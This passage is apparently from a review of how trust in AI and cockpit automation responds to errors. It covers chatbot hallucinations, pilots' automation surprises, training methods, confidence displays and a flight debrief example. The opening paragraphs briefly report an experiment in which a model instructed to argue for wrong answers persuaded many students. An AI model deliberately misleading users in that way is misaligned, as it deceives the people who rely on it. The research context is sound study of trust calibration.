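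Knowledge can partly replace feedback. In the first conversation, about a question the student had answered confidently, the model persuaded 84% of the students it contradicted when it argued for the correct answer and 57% when it argued for a wrong one. Professional knowledge may help in the same way. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants gave wrong recommendations lower trust ratings before they learned which ones were wrong.

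These results mean that an experiment with feedback after every answer probably overstates how much an error reduces trust in everyday use. However, they don't isolate the effect of a single error, and a model instructed to mislead may be more convincing than one that makes ordinary mistakes.

Trust can also depend on who corrects the error. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) found that a chatbot kept its credibility when it corrected its own mistake but lost credibility when a webpage or another chatbot corrected it.

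### What a user can learn from an error

The Dutch pilot whose aircraft turned back could learn one rule about the flight management system and use it to predict the next turn. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, distinguish this kind of automation, which repeats tasks according to static rules, from AI that makes decisions in new situations. Someone who catches a chatbot inventing a book title learns no comparable rule for predicting its next error. The same model may summarise a long report well and then miscount the letters in a word, an unevenness that Anthis and colleagues discuss as a "jagged frontier".

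Users have to guess how far an error generalises. Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed trivia questions with mathematics and made the AI confidently wrong about only one subject. Bets fell by 0.94 cents for that subject and by 0.53 cents for the other. Some spread of distrust is reasonable, because the same system answered both kinds of question, but users who stop consulting it altogether may lose sound help.

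The system can also change, and an update may remove the fault a user remembers or introduce one they have never seen. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by the time Jones and colleagues published their results. Users may also be slow to notice an improvement. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, participants' trust fell when an AI's advice about images got worse, and it did not return to its initial level when the advice improved. The researchers suspect that such shifts require frequent errors or long exposure, which is another reason to doubt that one error usually has a lasting effect.

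Expertise seems to make people react more strongly to the errors they see. In the Korean experiment, trust fell further among people who knew more about finance, and it also recovered more. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* reports that when a tool wrongly rejected the right drug, pharmacists lost the most trust if they had already accepted the drug themselves. Airline pilots' trust may be steadier because experienced pilots know the system as well as the subject. Financial knowledge helps people recognise bad advice even when they have only just started using the service.

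### Whether people stop taking the advice

Rated trust predicts the use of AI advice only loosely, as it does with cockpit automation. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists' rated trust explained about 6% of the variation in how far they moved towards the AI's advice. Operators tend to give a system another chance after it fails. In the construction robot experiment, *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, 90% of participants were willing to let the robot try again after one failure, even though their trust had fallen, and 63% were willing after two.

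Simple comparisons can exaggerate the effect of an error on reliance. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) looked at what people did after an AI recommendation that they seemed to consider an obvious mistake, because it contradicted a firm belief of theirs and hardly moved them. They adjusted their view after the next recommendation in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% of other cases. Once the researchers allowed for differences between people, rounds and recommendations, the gap shrank to 0.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Most of the people who ignored the next recommendation apparently seldom took any advice.

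Relying less on an AI adviser can make decisions worse if the adviser is good. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, had 160 people decide whether two photographs showed the same face, with help from a simulated system that was right 95% of the time. Those who trusted automation more relative to their own ability improved more with its help, but on average people working with the system were less accurate than the system alone.

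### Chatbot users and airline pilots

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 chatbot users, nearly all from Germany and Switzerland, about "hallucinations", false but plausible statements by a language model. Of those who described the effect on their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a minor loss and 31% a significant loss. In the roughly parallel survey of Dutch pilots, 59% reported no change and 9% chose the upper half of the scale.

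Many people in both groups kept their trust, but large losses were more common among chatbot users. The difference may be smaller or larger than it looks. The pilots described one event, while the chatbot users described their experience of hallucinations in general, and only 68% of them were sure they had encountered one. If the 49% with unchanged trust is a share of all the chatbot users, it may include many who had no error to react to. The share with unchanged trust among those who had knowingly encountered a hallucination could then be anywhere from 25% to 72%. These studies also don't show how airline pilots would react to an AI adviser. Only about half of the pilots in Miller and colleagues' survey would trust one to assist them.

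Some of the chatbot users lost trust when they read the questionnaire's example of a hallucination. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". That is a reasonable response to learning that earlier answers may also have contained errors. Chatbot users may not have noticed such errors at the time, whereas pilots can see whether an aircraft has followed its route, so most of their uneventful flights really were successes.

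Suppose someone has accepted 200 answers from a chatbot but checked only 20, all correct, and the next one they check is wrong. If they count every accepted answer as a success, the error lowers the chatbot's estimated reliability from 99.5% to 99.0%, using the formula given earlier. If they count only the answers they checked, the estimate falls from 95.5% to 91.3%, and they should expect about 16 errors among the 180 answers they never checked.

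## Training, information and displays that improve calibration

When automation surprises pilots or drivers, they have to judge what else it might get wrong, much like a chatbot user who finds one wrong answer. They should usually be more careful with that function in those conditions and otherwise rely on the automation as before. Training, advance information and better displays can all help people learn to do this, though few studies show both better-calibrated trust and better decisions.

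### Practising the unexpected

Airline pilots often practise failures they know are coming. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2022), in *Keep Calm and Reframe*, describe an experiment on whether less predictable practice prepares them better. Twenty airline pilots practised handling engine and rudder failures for about half an hour in a simulator of a light twin-propeller aircraft. Ten knew in advance what would fail and repeated the same runs. The other ten at first knew only that something would go wrong, and the type of failure, its timing and the wind kept changing.

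Every pilot then faced a new combination of faults. One engine lost more than half its thrust during take-off, and the rudder later lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten without it. Four pilots in the second group lost control in the air. The varied group did not name the faults any faster, but they managed speed and engine power better and found the events easier to understand.

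The two groups did about equally well in a different test, in which the airspeed indicator gradually became inaccurate. Varied practice apparently taught the pilots how an aircraft behaves with uneven thrust but did not make them better at handling surprises in general. The tests came straight after the practice, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasts.

That experiment involved manual flying, but Landman and colleagues also report one on autopilots. Forty-five private and other non-airline pilots took a course on autopilot functions and then faced a series of autopilot failures in the simulator. After each failure, they had to select the most helpful modes that still worked. Some heard about the failure and its solution beforehand, while others had to work it out and heard the answer afterwards. In a later test with new failures, the pilots who had worked things out for themselves found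 the solutions significantly faster.

The task in this second experiment is close to calibration, because the pilots had to stop using the faulty modes and keep using the rest. Landman and colleagues report only how quickly the pilots found a solution, so the effect on their trust is unknown.

### Teaching crews how to investigate

A general method for investigating problems might help crews handle failures that nobody has practised. *Training Sensemaking for the Modern Flight Deck* (Mohrmann and Field, 2017, revised 2026) tested one such method with 14 airline crews. The crew first stabilise the aircraft, deal with immediate threats and make a short-term plan to give themselves more time. They then identify the problem, act on it and plan further ahead, repeating these three steps as they learn more.

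In the test flight, one engine began to overheat after take-off. Lightning then disabled the thrust lever of the other engine and damaged the autothrust (Airbus's name for its autothrottle). Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues analysed ten crews in the same scenario in *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events*. They explain that the autothrust could still hold constant thrust but switched off as soon as it had to control speed. No manual described this fault, because the researchers had invented it. A crew who concluded that the autothrust had failed completely would have lost the use of the function that still worked.

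Three of Mohrmann and Field's crews had no training in the method. Seven had a two-hour session and a reference card, and four had the training plus a display of current risks and their causes. The training was meant to free more time for the later steps, but the seven crews with training and no display spent about three minutes longer on immediate threats than the untrained crews did. Some crews remembered the method halfway through the flight and went back over what they had already done.

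Crews with the display spent about 20 minutes longer acting on the problem, and 19 minutes longer on long-term planning, than crews with training alone. But they were often doing other things at the same time, and the difference disappeared once Mohrmann and Field adjusted for this. Only one of the two simulators had the display, so the simulator or the pilots who used it may also explain some of the difference. Safety scores did not clearly differ between the groups, but with groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. The experiment is better evidence that two hours is too short than that the method does not work.

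### The reset method

Stress can prevent pilots from using what they have learned. Some airlines therefore teach a short routine for recovering from startle (the body's reflex to something sudden, such as a bang) and surprise. Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues, in *Airline Pilots’ Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method*, interviewed ten pilots at a European airline that teaches one called the "reset". It has five steps:

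1. Announce the reset.
2. Press back into the seat, to avoid fixating on one instrument.
3. Breathe in from the abdomen and out slowly.
4. Tense and relax the shoulders and arms.
5. Check how the other pilot is doing.

The crew then call out everything they observe before drawing any conclusions. This step matters most for calibration, because a crew who settle on an explanation too early may blame the wrong system. The step might have helped the crew who shut down a healthy engine because they mistook a faulty valve for a fuel leak.

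All ten pilots liked the reset. One said that after using it, the crew noticed a warning light they had missed. But the pilots often used only some of the steps. They valued the check on their colleague most and used the muscle exercise least. Seven of the ten were instructors, who may be keener on such methods than most pilots.

The pilots saw no real benefit for automation surprises. One estimated that in 90% of these cases pilots "are fully aware but just expected something else". That matches the case of the Dutch pilot who understood almost at once why the aircraft had turned back. In a brief surprise like that, glancing at the active mode and waypoint probably helps more than a breathing exercise.

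The reset is more promising for the rarer events that frighten or confuse a crew, but pilots also feel the strongest urge to act immediately in those events. The method is therefore hardest to start when pilots need it most, which Vlaskamp and colleagues call the "startle paradox". They also noticed that some pilots described the bad effects of a surprise and then said they had not used the reset because they "weren't really surprised". Pilots answering the Dutch survey may have played down their reactions in the same way.

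Landman and colleagues tested a similar checklist, whose steps are calm down, observe, outline and lead. The 12 pilots who learned it completed every step in 90% of their test scenarios, far more consistently than the airline's pilots seem to use the reset. They made better decisions in some situations, but the checklist added to their workload and sometimes distracted them from more urgent tasks. The researchers have since worked on a shorter version that begins with flying the aircraft.

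### Explaining a system's limits

Advance information can prevent a surprise or make it easier to interpret. The German drivers who knew why their car might stop hardly lost any trust when it did. In *Calibrating Trust through Knowledge*, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2018) tested advance information with a far less capable car. Participants sat in the passenger seat of a driving simulator with an emergency stop button and met five hazards on a ten-minute drive. A strong system could handle four of them, and a weak system only one.

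After the first drive, a researcher explained the system's limits, such as a cheap camera that works badly in fog, and participants took a second drive. The results for the 21 people with the weak system were:

| | Before the explanation | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust in the system | 32% | 65% |
| People who crashed | 21 | 8 |
| Average number of needless stops | 0.5 | 2.7 |

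Among the 12 people with the strong system, trust rose from 54% to 71%. Their crashes and needless stops did not change significantly.

People used the weak system more safely after the explanation. They also made more needless stops, but everyone's first drive with the weak system had ended early in a crash, which left less time for such stops. Practice may also have contributed to the improvement, because the explanation always came before the second drive. A comparison group that heard no explanation did not gain trust between drives, but its members switched systems in between and so could not get used to either.

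The trust ratings are more worrying. After the explanation, people trusted the weak system almost as much as the strong one, even though it still failed at four hazards out of five. The gap in trust shrank from 22 percentage points to 5, although the change narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). If the change was real, the explanation made people's trust less sensitive to how capable a system was. A manufacturer could in principle win trust for a poor product by being frank about its faults.

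Khastgir and colleagues interpret the ratings more favourably, as a sign of better calibration. They had told participants that trusting a system means believing that it "does what it says on the box", and a car that fails exactly as described meets that definition. But a buyer could easily take the same rating to mean that the car is safe. Khastgir and colleagues themselves warn against combining a very weak system with a great deal of information. A better test of an explanation is whether people intervene when they should and leave the system alone when they can.

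### Which way an aid errs

Two aids can be right equally often and still need different kinds of checking. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias of an Automated*, gave 70 people an aid that marked possible mines in sonar images. Half the images contained a mine. The aid was right 83% of the time at both of its settings, but one setting produced more false alarms and fewer misses. The study's counts for each 100 images show what this means for the user:

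| Setting | Correct when the aid marked a mine | Correct when it marked nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Few false alarms | 39 of 45 (87%) | 44 of 55 (80%) |
| Many false alarms | 45 of 57 (79%) | 38 of 43 (88%) |

When the aid gives few false alarms, it makes more sense to recheck the images it left unmarked than the ones it marked. Frequent false alarms are a reason to recheck the marked images instead, unless missing a mine would do so much harm that every image needs rechecking.

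Half the participants knew the false-alarm rate at each setting. They trusted the aid more than the others did, and were about equally ready to report a mine at both settings. The uninformed participants reported mines more readily at the setting where the aid did. But the informed participants were no better at telling mines from other objects. The aid itself was of little use, since after practice participants were right 84% of the time without it and 81% or 82% with it.

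The instructions may have contributed to the problem. As published, they state that the setting with more false alarms may detect fewer mines, when it detected more. This could be a misprint in the article, but anyone who heard it would have been misled about what to check.

### Displays of current confidence

An average reliability figure does not show whether the automation is right at a given moment. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting*, tested a display that might show this. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw a continually updated indication of the aid's confidence.

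Pilots with the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. These results are stronger evidence than a rise in trust ratings would be, because the pilots' judgement and their flying both improved.

Such a display helps only if the stated confidence is accurate. In a study by Dhuliawala and colleagues, participants bet less on their judgements of an AI's answers after it had been confidently wrong several times. The display also would not have helped the Dutch pilot, because the flight management system (FMS) was following a valid route and could have indicated full confidence as the aircraft turned away from the runway. Before confirming the new approach, the pilot needed to see clearly where the aircraft would go next.

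### Change the operator or the cockpit?

De Boer and Dekker would rather improve the automation and help pilots understand it than train them to resist complacency. An airline can change its training within months, but redesigning a cockpit requires action by the manufacturer and the regulator.

Bahner and colleagues provide the best evidence for training operators to check more. Their participants checked an aid more thoroughly if they had seen it give wrong diagnoses in training. Landman and colleagues' results support a different kind of training. Their pilots improved by learning how the aircraft and the autopilot behave, which is closer to what De Boer and Dekker recommend than to a warning against complacency.

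McGuirl and Sarter's experiment is the clearest support for changing the equipment, because a different display alone reduced stalls. A design change also does not depend on a frightened pilot remembering a two-hour course. However, designers cannot anticipate every combination of faults, and every extra display or warning competes for the crew's attention.

In *Why we need more showers in the aircraft*, Mohrmann (2026) argues for preparing pilots for problems that no designer foresaw. He would have them assume at first that they do not understand an abnormal situation, and turn to a set procedure once they are sure it fits, because he considers mistaking a confusing problem for a simple one more dangerous than the reverse. This makes sense for autothrust damage that no manual describes, but would be excessive for the harmless events that made up most of the Dutch survey. Mohrmann also explored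 whether mindfulness training helps pilots think clearly, but found only tentative signs of benefit.

The better remedy depends largely on whether the surprise is likely to happen again. If many crews meet the same surprise, the manufacturer should remove its cause. For example, the FMS could require the crew to confirm a new approach when its first waypoint lies behind the aircraft. Until then, airlines can expose pilots to the turn in a simulator, without warning and in varied conditions. Training will remain the main defence against surprises that nobody has seen before.

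### Debriefing one surprise

Suppose the aircraft that turned back did so at 4,000 feet in clear weather, after a late runway change, and the crew corrected it within seconds. After landing, they might work through the event like this:

| Question | Answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | One pilot entered a new approach with lateral navigation (LNAV) on, and the aircraft banked away from the runway. | The crew record what they saw before they discuss the cause. |
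| Why? | The FMS made the first waypoint of the new approach active, and that waypoint was behind them. | They have no new reason to doubt the autopilot, or LNAV on an unchanged route. |
| How often? | Probably almost every time a crew does the same thing in the same position, and hardly ever otherwise. | The danger lies in one task, so an average over all flights is of little use. |
| How bad? | It cost a few seconds this time, but the same turn could be dangerous near high ground or other traffic. | A check is worthwhile even though this event was harmless. |
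| What should they check next time? | Whether the active waypoint is ahead of them before LNAV steers towards it. | If their airline's procedures allow, they select heading mode first and return to LNAV after the check. |

The second answer determines most of the others, so the crew should confirm it from the aircraft's data or the manual. If the correct waypoint was active and the aircraft still turned away, they may have found a fault. They should report it to the engineers, warn the next crew, and be wary of LNAV on that aircraft until someone finds the cause.
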